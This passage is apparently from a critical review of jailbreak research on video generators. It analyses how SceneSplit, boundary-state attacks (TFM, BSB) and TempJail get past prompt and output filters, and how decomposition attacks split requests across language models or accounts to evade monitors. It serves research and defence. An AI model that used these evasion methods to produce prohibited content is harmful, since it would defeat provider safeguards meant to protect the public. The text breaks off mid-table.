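Division alone raised the rate by 4.6 points, or about ten requests out of 220. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The standard error would be about 4.5 points if the two sets of results were independent, though it may be smaller because both versions used the same requests. On Hailuo, division had a clearer effect, raising the rate from 40.9% to 53.6%.

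Milder wording alone lowered the rate by three points on Veo 2 and raised it by only two on Hailuo, perhaps because the milder prompts also produced milder footage. With both changes, the rate reached 42.7% on Veo 2 and 56.4% on Hailuo. On Veo 2, the combination gained almost ten points, while the separate changes add up to less than two, which fits the narrowing argument. On Hailuo, the combined gain was close to the sum of the separate ones.

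Lee and colleagues call the division into scenes "the key factor". That is reasonable for a single attempt, especially on Hailuo. But on Veo 2, the division and milder wording together account for only about a fifth of the full method's gain over the benchmark prompts. The rest depends on what the attacker does after a failed attempt.

Repeated attempts alone don't explain the attack's success. When the language model wrote a completely new split after each failure, only 46.4% of requests succeeded within five attempts. If every new split had an independent 42.7% chance of success, about 94% would have succeeded. Some requests evidently kept failing however the model divided them.

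Revising one scene and keeping the rest worked much better, reaching 60.9% with the same maximum number of attempts. The best results came from revising the scene that VideoLLaMA3 judged most prominent in the failed video. Choosing the scene at random still reached 54.5%, so most of the benefit seems to come from feedback and keeping the other scenes rather than from finding the right scene.

This success complicates Lee and colleagues' explanation. After a harmless video, the language model makes a scene more explicit, which may put back some of what the original split removed. The attack would then depend on finding the most explicit wording that a service accepts. The paper doesn't report how many successful revisions made a scene more explicit and how many made it milder, so readers can't tell how often this happens.

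Stored successes raised the method's success rate by another nine points, from 69.1% to 78.2%, with the same limit of 15 attempts. The 220 results aren't independent, because a success on one request can help with a later one.

The results depend little on which language model writes the prompts. The success rate on Veo 2 stayed between 76% and 79% when Qwen-30B or Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced GPT-4o for splitting and revising. Most successful prompts were near the upper end of the range from two to five scenes, as one might expect if additional scenes narrow the output. But without the number of failed prompts with each number of scenes, it isn't clear whether prompts with more scenes worked better or the language model wrote more of them.

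### Scenes that are not harmless

The first premise doesn't hold for several of the prompts that Lee and colleagues published. The gore example includes dead bodies, the violence example includes armed intruders, and a sexual content example describes a partly undressed couple. Depending on the service's rules, a video of just one of these scenes could be a violation, with the harm visible in individual frames.

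The prompts for the forest and volcano clips fit the premise better, since each of their scenes could appear in an ordinary film.

Lee and colleagues cite low average scores from an automated moderation tool as evidence that the scenes are benign, but an average can hide one explicit scene among several mild ones. The divergence test gives some direct support, since 41 of its 45 single-scene videos were harmless, but it covers only five prompts. The paper doesn't say how many of the successful prompts in the main experiment would pass it.

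SceneSplit's success rates therefore cover at least two kinds of attack. Some of its prompts use temporal decomposition, while others keep an openly harmful scene and surround it with mild ones. The second kind can succeed because the mild scenes make the whole prompt look less suspicious, even if the order of the scenes doesn't matter.

### A generator without filters

Lee and colleagues repeated the main experiment on LTX-Video, an open-source generator without a safety filter. The benchmark prompts produced unsafe videos for 41.3% of requests, compared with 82.3% for SceneSplit. Because LTX-Video has no filter, filter evasion can't explain the increase.

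Without a filter, the benchmark prompts must have failed because the video didn't show enough of the prohibited content for GPT-4o to rate it unsafe. SceneSplit may have made the requests easier to depict by replacing a sometimes short or abstract prompt with a list of scenes that specifies people, objects and actions. This would be a form of narrowing, but it would work for any request that benefits from more detail.

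Some of the benchmark's prompts had already been altered to get past filters, which can make them harder for a generator to follow, and this may also have lowered the baseline. Chen and colleagues excluded these prompts from their sample, but Lee and colleagues sampled at random from the benchmark and don't mention removing them.

Some of the increase must also come from the larger number of attempts. SceneSplit could revise a scene after every harmless video, while the benchmark prompt was tried only once. The paper doesn't report results for partial versions of the attack on LTX-Video, so we can't separate the effect of splitting the request from the effects of clearer description and repeated revision.

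The commercial services' filters seem to have stopped many split requests for sexual content but few for violence. SceneSplit's success rate for pornography was 85% on LTX-Video, compared with 10% on Sora 2 and at most 60% on the other four commercial services. Its success rate for violence was 80% on LTX-Video and at least 90% on every commercial service. The comparison isn't exact because the services use different generators.

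### Recognisable people and copyright

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that SceneSplit has trouble with requests that depend on a particular person or character. Splitting the request and softening its wording tend to remove the features that make someone recognisable, so the generator produces a person with only a vague resemblance.

This limitation fits the narrowing argument. Several scenes can make an event likely because the event links them. If a vase is whole in one scene and in shards in the next, it must have broken in between. Scenes don't imply a person's identity in the same way, because a description of someone's hair, clothes and profession fits many people, and further scenes about what they do don't determine whose face appears. If the rule protected one famous vase rather than all vases, a prompt could describe its shape and colour at length and still produce a different vase.

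## Storyboards and clips requested one at a time

SceneSplit puts the whole story in one prompt, so the prompt check can examine all of it. A user could instead request each shot separately and join the clips in an ordinary editing program. No single request would contain the whole story, and the service might never receive the finished film.

### What each check has to work with

A user might want three shots: a cat beside a vase, the cat stretching out a paw, and the cat among shards on the floor. If one prompt describes all three, the prompt check can compare the shards with the whole vase, and the output check can examine the finished sequence. If the user requests each shot separately, the check on the third request receives only the cat and the shards. It can connect the shards to the vase only if the service has kept the earlier requests and includes them in the check.

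| How the user asks | What a prompt check could read | What an output check could see |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt with three scenes | All three descriptions | The whole sequence |
| Three requests from one account | The current description, plus any earlier ones the service kept | The current clip, plus any earlier ones the service kept |
| One account, with each clip extending the last | The new description and whatever the service carries over | The new footage, or the whole lengthened clip |
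| Accounts or services that nobody can connect | One description | One clip |

The table shows what information a check could have, which may differ from what any provider's check uses. For example, a check that received all three scenes in a single prompt but classified them one by one would also miss the connection between them.

### Features for longer videos

A storyboard lets the user describe several shots in order, while a multi-shot prompt puts those descriptions into one text. Clip extension continues a finished clip. Some models, such as Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash, also let the user supply the first and last frames.

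The user can't tell from a storyboard's layout what the checks receive. The service might merge the descriptions into one prompt, or generate each shot separately and join the results. Either way, it has the whole storyboard and could check it as a sequence, but a filter attached to the generator might receive only one shot at a time. Similarly, if the service extends a clip using only its last frame, and a vase shown earlier has left the picture by then, the next check has no evidence of the vase.

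OpenAI has withdrawn Sora, but Google still sells its Gemini Omni models. The filters Google Cloud describes could approve every shot in a project without comparing the shots with each other. Customers can't easily tell whether a provider also compares shots, because they see only a video or a refusal.

### What the generator no longer fills in

Single-prompt attacks work partly because a generator asked for a whole vase and then shards tends to fill in the moment of breaking. It can't do this when each shot is requested separately. One clip shows the intact vase, another shows the shards, and the joined film cuts between them, so the harm is only implied.

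Write A + B for the film made by joining clips A and B. Joining creates a new violation if

J(A) = 0 and J(B) = 0, but J(A + B) = 1.

Clips requested one at a time can each be acceptable but break a rule when played together. This can happen when the rule prohibits suggesting that a cat broke a vase, or when each clip contains half the letters of an insult. If the rule prohibits only showing the break, one clip will usually have to show it, and a good check of that clip could catch it.

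Requests that specify the first and last frames are an exception, because the user provides both moments in one request and the generator creates the transition. The user could also get the missing shot from an open-source generator without filters.

Separate clips may not fit together. The cat, the vase or the room can change between clips, and viewers link shots more readily when the shots seem to share a place and time. A reference picture can reduce this problem, but it also gives the service more evidence to check.

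Two published attacks on video generators, *TEAR* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2025) and SceneSplit, come close to this case, but neither requests shots separately and joins the clips afterwards. *TEAR* describes an unsafe video that results from joining individually harmless prompts. Both attacks submit one combined prompt for each video. The evidence below comes from language models, and applying it to video is an inference.

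### Safe parts and harmful combinations

Researchers who study language models call the technique a decomposition attack. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define it as splitting a harmful goal h into requests q_1 to q_k such that

q_1 ∪ … ∪ q_k ⊨ h, but q_i ⊭ h for every i.

Here ⊨ means "is enough to accomplish". The definition has the same form as the one for sequence-only harm, with requests in place of frames. A check that approves each q_i shows only that no single request is enough, not what the requests accomplish together.

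The parts can also come from different models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that often complies. Each of the 300 tasks called for working code with a deliberate security flaw. The capable model wrote sound code, and the weaker model added the flaw. Together, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B succeeded on 43% of the tasks, as judged by GPT-4, while neither exceeded about 3% alone. Mistral 7B gained less from the method, succeeding on 24% alone and 50% when paired with Claude.

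Jones and colleagues also studied images, using DALL-E 3 to produce an innocuous picture and a weaker model to edit it into an explicit one. This is the closest parallel to a film that combines harmless shots from a commercial service with a prohibited shot from an unfiltered generator. In both cases, the openly harmful step takes place where the commercial provider has no check.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested whether a guarded model's answers to smaller questions could help a weak model solve a problem that the guarded model refuses. They wrote 50 difficult multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly, largely because it refused. Splitting the questions raised the rate to 45.3%, and an improved attack reached 50.6%, though some correct answers may have been guesses.

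Safety training still blocked many of the smaller questions, and GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of them. Splitting also made little difference for models that refused less often, such as o3-mini, which scored 77.7% when asked directly and 82.0% with the standard decomposition attack.

### Monitors that follow one user

A service can respond by keeping a history for each user. Brown and colleagues first measured how well a safety classifier, Llama Guard, could identify harmful fragments one at a time. They used AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. Llama Guard scored 0.60, and 0.76 after training on examples of the attack. The test was demanding because the harmless fragments came from questions in the same field, which models normally answer.

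Their monitor then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and gave them to a model to judge together. This raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained classifier as the judge, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger model, Llama 3 70B. Keeping the most suspicious prompts worked better than keeping the most recent ones, because an attacker can push old requests out of a fixed window by sending harmless ones. But harmless requests still made every monitor tested less reliable and caused more false alarms.

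Pramod and colleagues found a smaller benefit from reading the conversation history. They tested monitors on 1,165 synthetic conversations, half of them leading to a harmful goal, in which an AI agent carried out a series of requests. A monitor that read only the agent's current message had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for one that read the whole conversation. With false alarms limited to 10% of the harmless conversations, the first monitor caught 78% of the harmful ones and the second caught 96%.

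The single-message monitor probably did so well because the agent often took a plainly harmful step before reaching the final goal. A clip of shards contains no such clue, so earlier requests may matter more for video.

The monitors were worse at timing. Pramod and colleagues counted a first alarm as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. The whole-conversation monitor's first alarm was well timed in 17% of harmful cases, and the best monitor's in 50%. Nearly all the badly timed alarms came too early. Some came only one message early, after the user's request but before the agent's response, and would still be useful. Others were triggered by preparation that was harmless in itself. A video monitor with the same tendency might block the shot of a cat beside an intact vase, which would stop the prohibited film but also many innocent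 ones.

### Monitors that work across accounts

Keeping a history for each user doesn't help if the requests come from several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for cyberattacks split across accounts. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group accumulates enough evidence, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether they form an attack.

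In simulated traffic, this monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier than one that checked each conversation separately, and it added almost no delay for about 99% of requests. Its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. This limitation may also apply to large video services, which have a lot of harmless traffic.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no account information. It trains a network to place fragments of the same harmful goal close together, even when they share little wording. The system blocks a new request if it falls close enough to an earlier one. A second network recognises near-repeats of old requests and reuses the earlier decision, so popular harmless questions don't trigger the block.

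TwinGate stopped at least one fragment of more than 76% of harmful goals while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A monitor with a fixed window of recent requests blocked more than 10% of harmless requests. Even at 0.2%, a service that receives a million harmless requests a day would wrongly block 2,000 of them.

In one test, TwinGate first blocked the attack at fragment 2.65 on average. That may be early enough when the attacker needs many answers, but a film that depends on a single cut needs only two shots. To stop it, a monitor would have to act on the second request, with only that request and the first as evidence.

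Monitoring also has a limit that better training can't remove. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove that if a service can't link accounts, the requests alone don't reveal who will combine the answers. A decorator might ask for the vase, a pet owner for the cat and a potter for the shards. One person using three accounts could send the same requests, and the monitor would have to treat both cases alike.

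They also tested ten defences, and none reliably stopped attacks while keeping false blocks within the limits set for the tests. This is consistent with TwinGate's results, because the harmless requests in these tests asked for the same functions as the attacker's fragments, which made the two much harder to tell apart. They conclude that an effective defence needs something beyond the requests themselves, such as reliable links between accounts, a cost for opening new ones, or control over how people use the answers.

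### What changes when the parts are shots

A film's meaning depends on an order that the service may never learn. The user can request the shards first and the whole vase last, then rearrange the clips. With n clips, the number of different films that use at least two of them, each no more than once, is

Σ n! / (n − k)!, for k from 2 to n.

Three clips give 12 possible films, five give 320, and ten give 9,864,090, even before the user trims any of them. A monitor could check whether any arrangement of the clips would break the rule without examining each film. But the more clips a project contains, the more likely it is that some arrangement would, even if the user never intends to make it. For example, a documentary about mending pottery needs clips of both whole vases and shards, which could also be arranged to suggest a vase being smashed.

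Other shots in the project can help the monitor tell such cases apart. Requests for a workbench, a pot of glue and a restored vase make the shards less suspicious, but they are weak evidence of an innocent purpose because the user can leave those clips out of the final film.

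## Giving only the beginning and the end

If one prompt describes a whole vase and then its shards, a text-to-video generator may fill in the moment when the vase breaks, which a film joined from separate clips can skip. Two attacks from 2026 rely on this. *Two Frames Matter* (Chen and colleagues, March) presented TFM, and *Between Safe Boundaries* (Peng and colleagues, July) presented BSB.

Both attacks reduce a prohibited request to descriptions of the moments before and after an event, called its boundary states. The prompt might describe a cat beside a vase at the edge of a table, then the same cat beside shards on the floor. The prompt check would find no mention of the vase falling or breaking, and the attacker would rely on the generator to show it.

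TFM and BSB deliberately describe only the beginning and the end, leaving out the event in between. SceneSplit's two to five scenes can also leave out the event, or describe every stage of it in milder language.

Besides omitting the middle event, both attacks reword the descriptions of the beginning and end to remove terms that a filter might recognise. BSB also runs an automated search, which compares many pairs of descriptions as text and generates videos for only a few, an average of 2.46 per request with Veo 3.1. The search scores each pair by prompting a language model to guess the missing event, and a defender could use a language model in the same way.

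### The sum over possible middles

Chen and colleagues write the idea as a formula:

P(Y | X_B) = Σ P(Y | Z, X_B) × P(Z | x_1, x_T), summed over all Z

X_B is the boundary prompt, which contains x_1 and x_T, text descriptions of the first and last frames. Z is one possible course of events between those frames, and Y is the finished video. The first factor is the probability of Y given Z, and the second is the probability that the generator produces Z.

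To find the chance of a prohibited video, replace Y with "the video shows the vase breaking". With invented numbers, the sum might look like this:

| What happens in the middle | Chance of this middle | Chance that the video then shows a break | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vase falls and smashes | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| The clip cuts to the shards | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| The vase gradually turns into shards | 20% | 25% | 5% |
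| Total | 100% | | 50% |

The 90% allows for clips in which the table hides the impact. The 25% allows for transformations that a viewer would accept as breaking.

The formula applies the law of total probability, so it holds for every generator. For one that always cuts straight to the shards, the total would be zero. The attack therefore depends on a separate, empirical claim that a generator given a harmless beginning and end is likely to produce a middle that breaks the rule.

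The formula also assumes that the two descriptions alone determine how likely each middle is, and the argument built on it assumes that the video shows both states. Describing both states in text doesn't guarantee that the video will show them. Liao and colleagues found that open models given two events in order often show mainly the first or blend the two. Current generators produce all the frames together, but treating Z as a separate choice doesn't affect the argument.

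The formula leaves out the safety checks. With them included, the success rate is a product of three probabilities:

success rate = P(prompt accepted) × P(video unsafe | prompt accepted) × P(video returned | prompt accepted, video unsafe)

Suppose there is no output check, so the last factor is 1. If the prompt check accepts 30% of plain requests for a breaking vase and 90% of the accepted ones show the break, the plain prompt succeeds 27% of the time. If the check accepts 90% of boundary prompts and half of those show the break, the boundary prompt succeeds 45% of the time. The attacker gains 18 points even though the generator shows the break less reliably from a boundary prompt. If the check accepted only half of the boundary prompts, their success rate would be 25%, slightly below the plain prompt's 27%.

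A higher success rate could mean that the generator is good at supplying omitted events or that the prompt check is bad at noticing them. Both Chen and colleagues and Peng and colleagues emphasise the first explanation.

### How reliably generators fill the gap

Research on harmless videos gives some reason to doubt that a generator will supply the missing event. In *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-source image-to-video generators on 50 simulated scenes of chain reactions, such as one object hitting another and setting it moving. Each generator received the first frame and one of three prompts. The shortest prompt described only the starting state, another added the event that sets off the chain, and the fullest described the main events from start to finish.

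An automated evaluator then answered questions about whether the right events had happened in the right order. With the shortest prompt, the generators averaged about 0.19 on this measure, and the best scored 0.36. The scores rose when the prompt described more of the coming events. Most of the failures Li and colleagues examined were basic ones, in which objects didn't stay consistent or an event never happened.

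These results suggest that leaving an event out of a prompt makes it less likely to appear, but they don't transfer directly to TFM and BSB. A chain reaction is harder to depict than a falling vase, and a boundary prompt states the outcome, which the shortest prompt in this test did not. Commercial generators may also do better than the open ones.

A generator can also avoid the middle by cutting straight from the beginning to the end. *MSBench* (2026), a benchmark of videos with several shots, includes requests for gradual transitions between shots. Of the transitions it detected in response to these requests, 96.3% of Kling 3.0's were hard cuts, compared with less than 10% for each of Veo 3.1, Seedance 2.0 and MiniMax H3. These figures cover editing transitions, so they don't measure how often a generator skips an event that the prompt omits. But they show that generators differ widely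 in how they get from one picture to the next, and the same boundary prompt might produce a vase smashing on one service and a cut on another.

A smooth, uncut clip can still skip the event. *No Corners Cut* (2026) introduces a benchmark for videos whose prompt changes during generation, with 1,800 such changes and no scene cuts. It checks whether the video finishes the earlier activity and establishes what the new event requires, separately from whether the motion looks smooth. For example, a vase could melt smoothly into a heap of shards without the impact that a real break requires.

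The most direct evidence comes from Fang and colleagues, who reran TFM behind a prompt check on CogVideoX-5B, a small model whose two-second clips leave little time for a complete event. The check never blocked a TFM prompt, but 84% of the attempts produced a safe video. In the product above, the first factor (passing the check) was therefore 1, and the second (producing the harm) was at most 0.16.

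### Results on commercial services

Like Chen and colleagues, Peng and colleagues used 700 requests from T2VSafetyBench, 50 from each subdivision. The table compares their attacks with the benchmark's own prompts and with the strongest earlier method in each study. For TFM, that method was VEIL, which replaces explicit wording with indirect cues but isn't designed to leave out the middle of an event. For BSB, it was SceneSplit.

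| Service | Benchmark prompt | Strongest earlier method | Boundary-state attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixVerse | 28% | 45% (VEIL) | 52% (TFM) |
| Hailuo | 33% | 48% (VEIL) | 60% (TFM) |
| Kling 2.1 | 35% | 46% (VEIL) | 49% (TFM) |
| Seedance, in the TFM study | 34% | 44% (VEIL) | 45% (TFM) |
| Veo 3.1 | 39.2% | 56.0% (SceneSplit) | 69.6% (BSB) |
| Sora 2 | 32.7% | 52.3% (SceneSplit) | 60.4% (BSB) |
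| Seedance, in the BSB study | 36.1% | 51.4% (SceneSplit) | 61.3% (BSB) |
| Kling 1 | 35.3% | 56.0% (SceneSplit) | 64.6% (BSB) |

Both attacks had the highest average on every service in their own study. TFM's lead over VEIL averaged about six points, ranging from 12 on Hailuo to one on Seedance. Since VEIL doesn't depend on leaving out the middle, rewording alone can apparently achieve most of what TFM does. BSB's lead over SceneSplit was larger, averaging about ten points, which Peng and colleagues report as a relative gain of 18.6%.

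Both sets of numbers contain small inconsistencies. TFM's results for the 14 subdivisions average about 51% on Kling and 48% on Seedance, slightly above the totals Chen and colleagues report. In the BSB study, each subdivision's rate should be a multiple of two percentage points, because it is based on 50 requests. Three of the benchmark-prompt rates for Veo 3.1 are 41%, 55% and 5%, so that baseline may have used a different number of requests. Neither inconsistency changes which method ranked first.

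Fang and colleagues compared BSB and TFM directly, and BSB succeeded more often within five attempts (34.3% versus 19.1%). The table doesn't show which method is better, because its results for the two come from teams that used different services, judges and procedures.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

Chen and colleagues tested TFM with parts removed to find out what each part contributes. The table shows averages over the four services. They tested the partial versions on 25 requests from each subdivision instead of 50.

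| Version | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Benchmark prompt | 32.5% |
| Rewording without boundary states | 15% |
| Boundary states without rewording | 21% |
| Boundary states plus a description of the middle | 31.5% |
| Full TFM | 51.5% |

Boundary states without rewording did worse than the plain request, by 11 points. The smaller sample makes the comparison less exact, but with 350 requests on each of four services, or 1,400 results, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap varied by service. Boundary states alone reached 27% on PixVerse, compared with 28% for the plain prompt, and 24% on Hailuo, compared with 33%.

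This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the attack succeeds because it omits the middle. If the generator reliably supplied the missing event and the prompt check detected only harmless descriptions, the omission should have helped by itself. At least one of those conditions must often have failed. The generator may have skipped the event, or the descriptions of the beginning and end may have been explicit enough to trigger a refusal. A description of the aftermath of violence, for example, can be as graphic as a description of the violence. The averages don't distinguish refusals from harmless videos, so they can't show which failure was more common.

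Rewording alone did even worse, at 15%. Milder words can produce milder footage, as SceneSplit's results on Veo 2 also suggested. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two parts complement each other, and the rise to 51.5% when they are combined supports this. They also call the boundary states the primary scaffold, because removing them lowered the rate more than removing the rewording did. However, VEIL reached about 46% without omitting the middle. The 15% may therefore reflect this rewording step, which Chen and colleagues designed for boundary descriptions, more than rewording in general.

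When Chen and colleagues applied the same two steps in the opposite order, the average fell from 51.5% to 40.5%. Both orders reduce the request to a beginning and an end, so the 11-point drop must come from how the descriptions are worded.

The version that adds a description of the middle seems the most direct test, since it restores what the attack leaves out. Its rate was 20 points below the full attack's. Chen and colleagues argue that the extra description gives the generator less freedom to fill the gap. A simpler explanation is that a description of the middle is the most likely to mention the prohibited event, so the prompt check has more to catch. In that case, the omission helps because it hides the event from the check, and the generator might show the event even more reliably if the prompt described it.

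It is also unclear what the 31.5% should be compared with. Chen and colleagues describe this version as boundary prompting with an added middle, and say it is weak partly because a middle description can't replace the rewording step. If they left the rewording out, the 31.5% should be compared with the 21% for boundary states alone, and adding the middle raised the rate by about ten points instead of lowering it by 20.

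The BSB experiments give better evidence that boundary states matter. On Veo 3.1, Peng and colleagues removed the boundary states and had the automated search reword the original request directly. The rate fell from 69.6% to 45.2%, only six points above the benchmark prompts. It fell less, to 52.7%, when they kept the boundary states but replaced the full search with a simpler rewording procedure, and to 60.4% when they removed feedback from test videos.

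Still, the 24-point drop doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. The prompt check can recognise a reworded request that still describes the whole event, however carefully the search chooses the words. Boundary states give the search starting descriptions that the check is more likely to accept. That could raise the success rate even if the generator were no better at inferring an event than at following a description of one.

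An experiment could separate the explanations by running three prompts on a capable generator without filters: the plain request, the beginning and end states alone, and those states with the middle described. With no filters to evade, any difference in the results would come from the generator. For the vase, the experimenter would count how many clips from each prompt showed it breaking.

### Which requests gain the most

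If the attacks succeed because their prompts leave out the middle, the gains should be large for requests whose harm lies in a sequence of events, such as those in T2VSafetyBench's sequential action category. The next table gives averages over the four services in each study.

| Subdivision | Benchmark prompt (TFM study) | TFM | Benchmark prompt (BSB study) | SceneSplit (BSB study) | BSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
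| Pornography | 22.5% | 91.0% | 25.5% | 35.5% | 72.0% |
| Gore | 44.0% | 74.0% | 51.8% | 74.5% | 88.0% |
| Violence | 64.0% | 76.0% | 52.0% | 73.5% | 82.5% |
| Illegal activities | 67.0% | 68.0% | 54.5% | 77.5% | 82.0% |
| Public figures | 8.0% | 34.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% | 27.5% |
| Sequential action | 54.0% | 62.5% | 50.0% | 69.5% | 66.0% |
| Dynamic variation | 28.5% | 38.5% | 35.0% | 69.0% | 74.0% |
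| Coherent contextual risk | 26.5% | 38.5% | 27.5% | 44.0% | 54.0% |

TFM raised the success rate for pornography by 68.5 percentage points and the rate for sequential action by 8.5. Each average covers 200 requests, so a difference of 8.5 points could be chance. Sequential action started from a higher rate and had less room to improve, but TFM also turned a smaller share of its failures into successes, less than a fifth compared with about 88% for pornography.

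Pornography is also a poor fit for the theory. A vase breaks in an instant, so someone can describe the moments before and after without mentioning the break, but a sexual scene is usually prohibited throughout, with no harmless beginning and end to describe. VEIL, which doesn't leave out the middle, averaged 87.5% for pornography, only 3.5 points below TFM. When Chen and colleagues removed the rewording from TFM, the rate for pornography fell from 91% to 33%, still above the plain prompts' 22.5%. Giving only the beginning and end may therefore have helped a little, but rewording accounts for most of the gain.

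Without boundary states, TFM's success rate for sequential action fell from 63% to 21%, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that the boundaries are crucial for harm that unfolds over time. But the plain prompts, with neither boundary states nor rewording, succeeded 54% of the time. Rewording alone seems to have lowered the rate by more than 30 points, perhaps by removing the details that made the action harmful. Adding the boundary states reversed that drop and brought the rate 9 points above that of the plain prompts.

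The gains correlate more closely with how strongly services resist the plain request than with how much its harm depends on time. Requests about illegal activities often concern events that unfold over time, but plain prompts already succeeded in 67% of cases, and TFM raised this only to 68%. TFM had much more room for improvement with pornography, presumably because filters easily recognise explicit requests for it.

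In Peng and colleagues' study, BSB raised the average success rate on sequential-action requests by 16 points over the plain prompts, while SceneSplit raised it by 19.5. SceneSplit succeeded on 68% of these requests on Sora 2 and 72% on Kling, compared with 54% and 68% for BSB. The two methods tied on Seedance, and BSB was four points ahead on Veo 3.1. The Sora 2 gap is only seven requests out of 50, so SceneSplit may not be better, but there is no sign here that leaving out the middle works better than describing several scenes. Sequential action was the only subdivision in which BSB's average was lower than SceneSplit's. BSB's biggest lead, 36.5 points, was again for pornography.

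The first and last moments of a harmful action don't always determine the steps between them. The vase leaves the same shards whether the cat knocked it over or someone stumbled into the table. SceneSplit can specify the steps, whereas a boundary prompt leaves them up to the generator. If the rule prohibited only videos of a cat deliberately breaking a vase, many of the videos generated from a boundary prompt wouldn't break it.

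Boundary states should suit dynamic variation, in which one thing turns into another, because the beginning and the end describe almost all of the change. BSB did gain 39 points there, but SceneSplit gained 34, and TFM gained only ten on average and none on Kling.

Like SceneSplit, neither attack does well with public figures or copyright, though both improve on the plain prompts. Peng and colleagues suggest that these requests also require the generator to draw a recognisable face or logo.

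### What ends up on the screen

When the generator supplies the omitted event, the harm is usually visible in individual frames, as it was when the vase smashed on camera. Leaving the event out of the prompt therefore doesn't hide it from a check that samples frames densely enough.

TFM's results count only harm visible in a single frame, because GPT-4o had to flag at least one still for a video to count as unsafe. Some of BSB's successes could involve harm that appears only across several frames, because GPT-5 received one frame per second together with the prompt and judged them as a set.

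The services nevertheless returned these videos. According to Chen and colleagues, all four services in the TFM study check their output, so those checks must have missed or allowed stills that GPT-4o rated unsafe. The checks may sample fewer frames, or apply a more lenient standard than GPT-4o.

Chen and colleagues list Hailuo and Kling as having no prompt check, yet TFM raised the rate for pornography from 22% to 96% on Hailuo and to 94% on Kling. If the list is correct, the attack must have worked by changing the footage rather than by evading a prompt check, perhaps by making the footage explicit enough for GPT-4o to flag but mild enough for the service to return. If the list is wrong, as it may be for Kling, an undisclosed prompt check would explain the increase more simply.

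A frame described in the prompt can also be harmful on its own, regardless of what the generator adds between the beginning and the end. If the request is for gore, the final state may include a severe injury, so the last frame would break the rule even if the clip cut away from everything in between. Such a boundary prompt hides the cause of the injury but still asks for the prohibited image.

If the clip skips the event, the harm is only implied, so the attack fails under a rule that bans showing the event. A gradual transformation could instead produce harm that is visible only across the sequence of frames, but neither team reports how often its videos did this.

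## Harm carried by motion from a harmless first image

In TFM, the boundary-state attack by Chen and colleagues, the attacker describes the beginning and end of an event in words. With an image-to-video generator, the attacker can instead supply the first frame as a picture and describe only what should change. The picture can show an ordinary scene and the instruction can name an ordinary movement, so the prohibited event doesn't have to appear in either.

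Suppose J is again a judge who makes no mistakes, x is the picture, p is the instruction, and M(x, p) is the resulting clip. The attacker wants

J(x) = 0 and J(p) = 0, but J(M(x, p)) = 1.

The instruction often means little without the picture. An instruction to let go is harmless as text, and so is a picture of someone holding a vase out of a window, but together they describe a vase falling into the street.

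### Three ways motion can break a rule

Motion can change the meaning of the first image. Suppose it shows a cracked vase with a hand on each side. In the video, the hands could press the halves together to mend the vase or pull them apart to break it. A still of the separated halves could come from either version, so the harm lies only in the sequence.

An object can also turn into something else during the video. The first image might show a teapot at the edge of a shelf, which becomes a vase as it falls. Checking that image would reveal no vase, but a single frame from the moment the vase hits the floor would show it breaking. In other cases the change itself is the violation, as in the T2VSafetyBench example of a person who becomes an animal.

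Finally, a series of ordinary actions can add up to a prohibited act. For example, a clip might show someone picking up a vase, carrying it to an open window, holding it outside and letting go. If a rule prohibits dropping vases out of windows, the frames viewed in order show a violation, even if each sampled still looks innocent. A clip that ends there only implies a violation of the rule against showing a vase being broken.

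T2VSafetyBench only partly separates these three cases. Its dynamic variation category covers objects that change into something else, but its sequential action category can include both of the others.

### Three trials of a divided request

Lu and colleagues released TempJail, an attack on image-to-video services, in August 2026, and ACM Multimedia accepted the paper. They first ran three trials to find out when a simple division works.

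It worked for the swear word on a television, where the picture supplied the first letters and the generator completed the word.

The second request was a story with several characters, a conversation, and a move from a village road into a room. Only the story as a whole suggested a crime. The researchers turned the first part into a picture and submitted the rest as the instruction, but the generator couldn't follow the instruction and the video didn't preserve the story.

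A first image fixes only one moment, so the instruction still had to cover a meeting, a conversation and a change of place in one short clip. Similarly, an image of a cat in a garden would help little if the instruction then had to bring the cat indoors, onto a table and over to a vase.

In the third request, a person in a station presses a button on a small device and an explosion follows. The service blocked the request when the picture or the text made the danger explicit.

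Lu and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to reduce a complex story to a starting state and the way it changes, and make both look harmless. The trials include one example of each problem, so they illustrate the argument more than they test it.

Only the television example plausibly contains harm that exists solely in the sequence of frames. A single frame can show an explosion, though not who caused it, and the crime in the village story is implied.

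### How TempJail works

TempJail uses a language model to turn the prohibited request into a caption for the first image and an instruction for what should happen over time. An image generator draws the first image from the caption, and TempJail alters it to hide its content. The language model words the instruction mildly, follows a fixed sentence pattern, and ties the instruction to something in the image. The attacker then submits both together.

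The first image therefore only looks harmless. Unlike the picture of a vase held out of a window, it contains something related to the violation, which the attacker intends the service's check to miss.

Lu and colleagues don't describe any revision after a failed attempt, whereas SceneSplit and BSB both use the returned videos to revise later attempts. An attempt counts as a success only if the first image, the instruction and the video all pass the service's checks.

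### Results by service and category

The researchers tested four commercial services with 700 requests from T2VSafetyBench, 50 from each category. The table shows the attack success rates, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

| Subdivision | Kling | Seedance | Veo | PixVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
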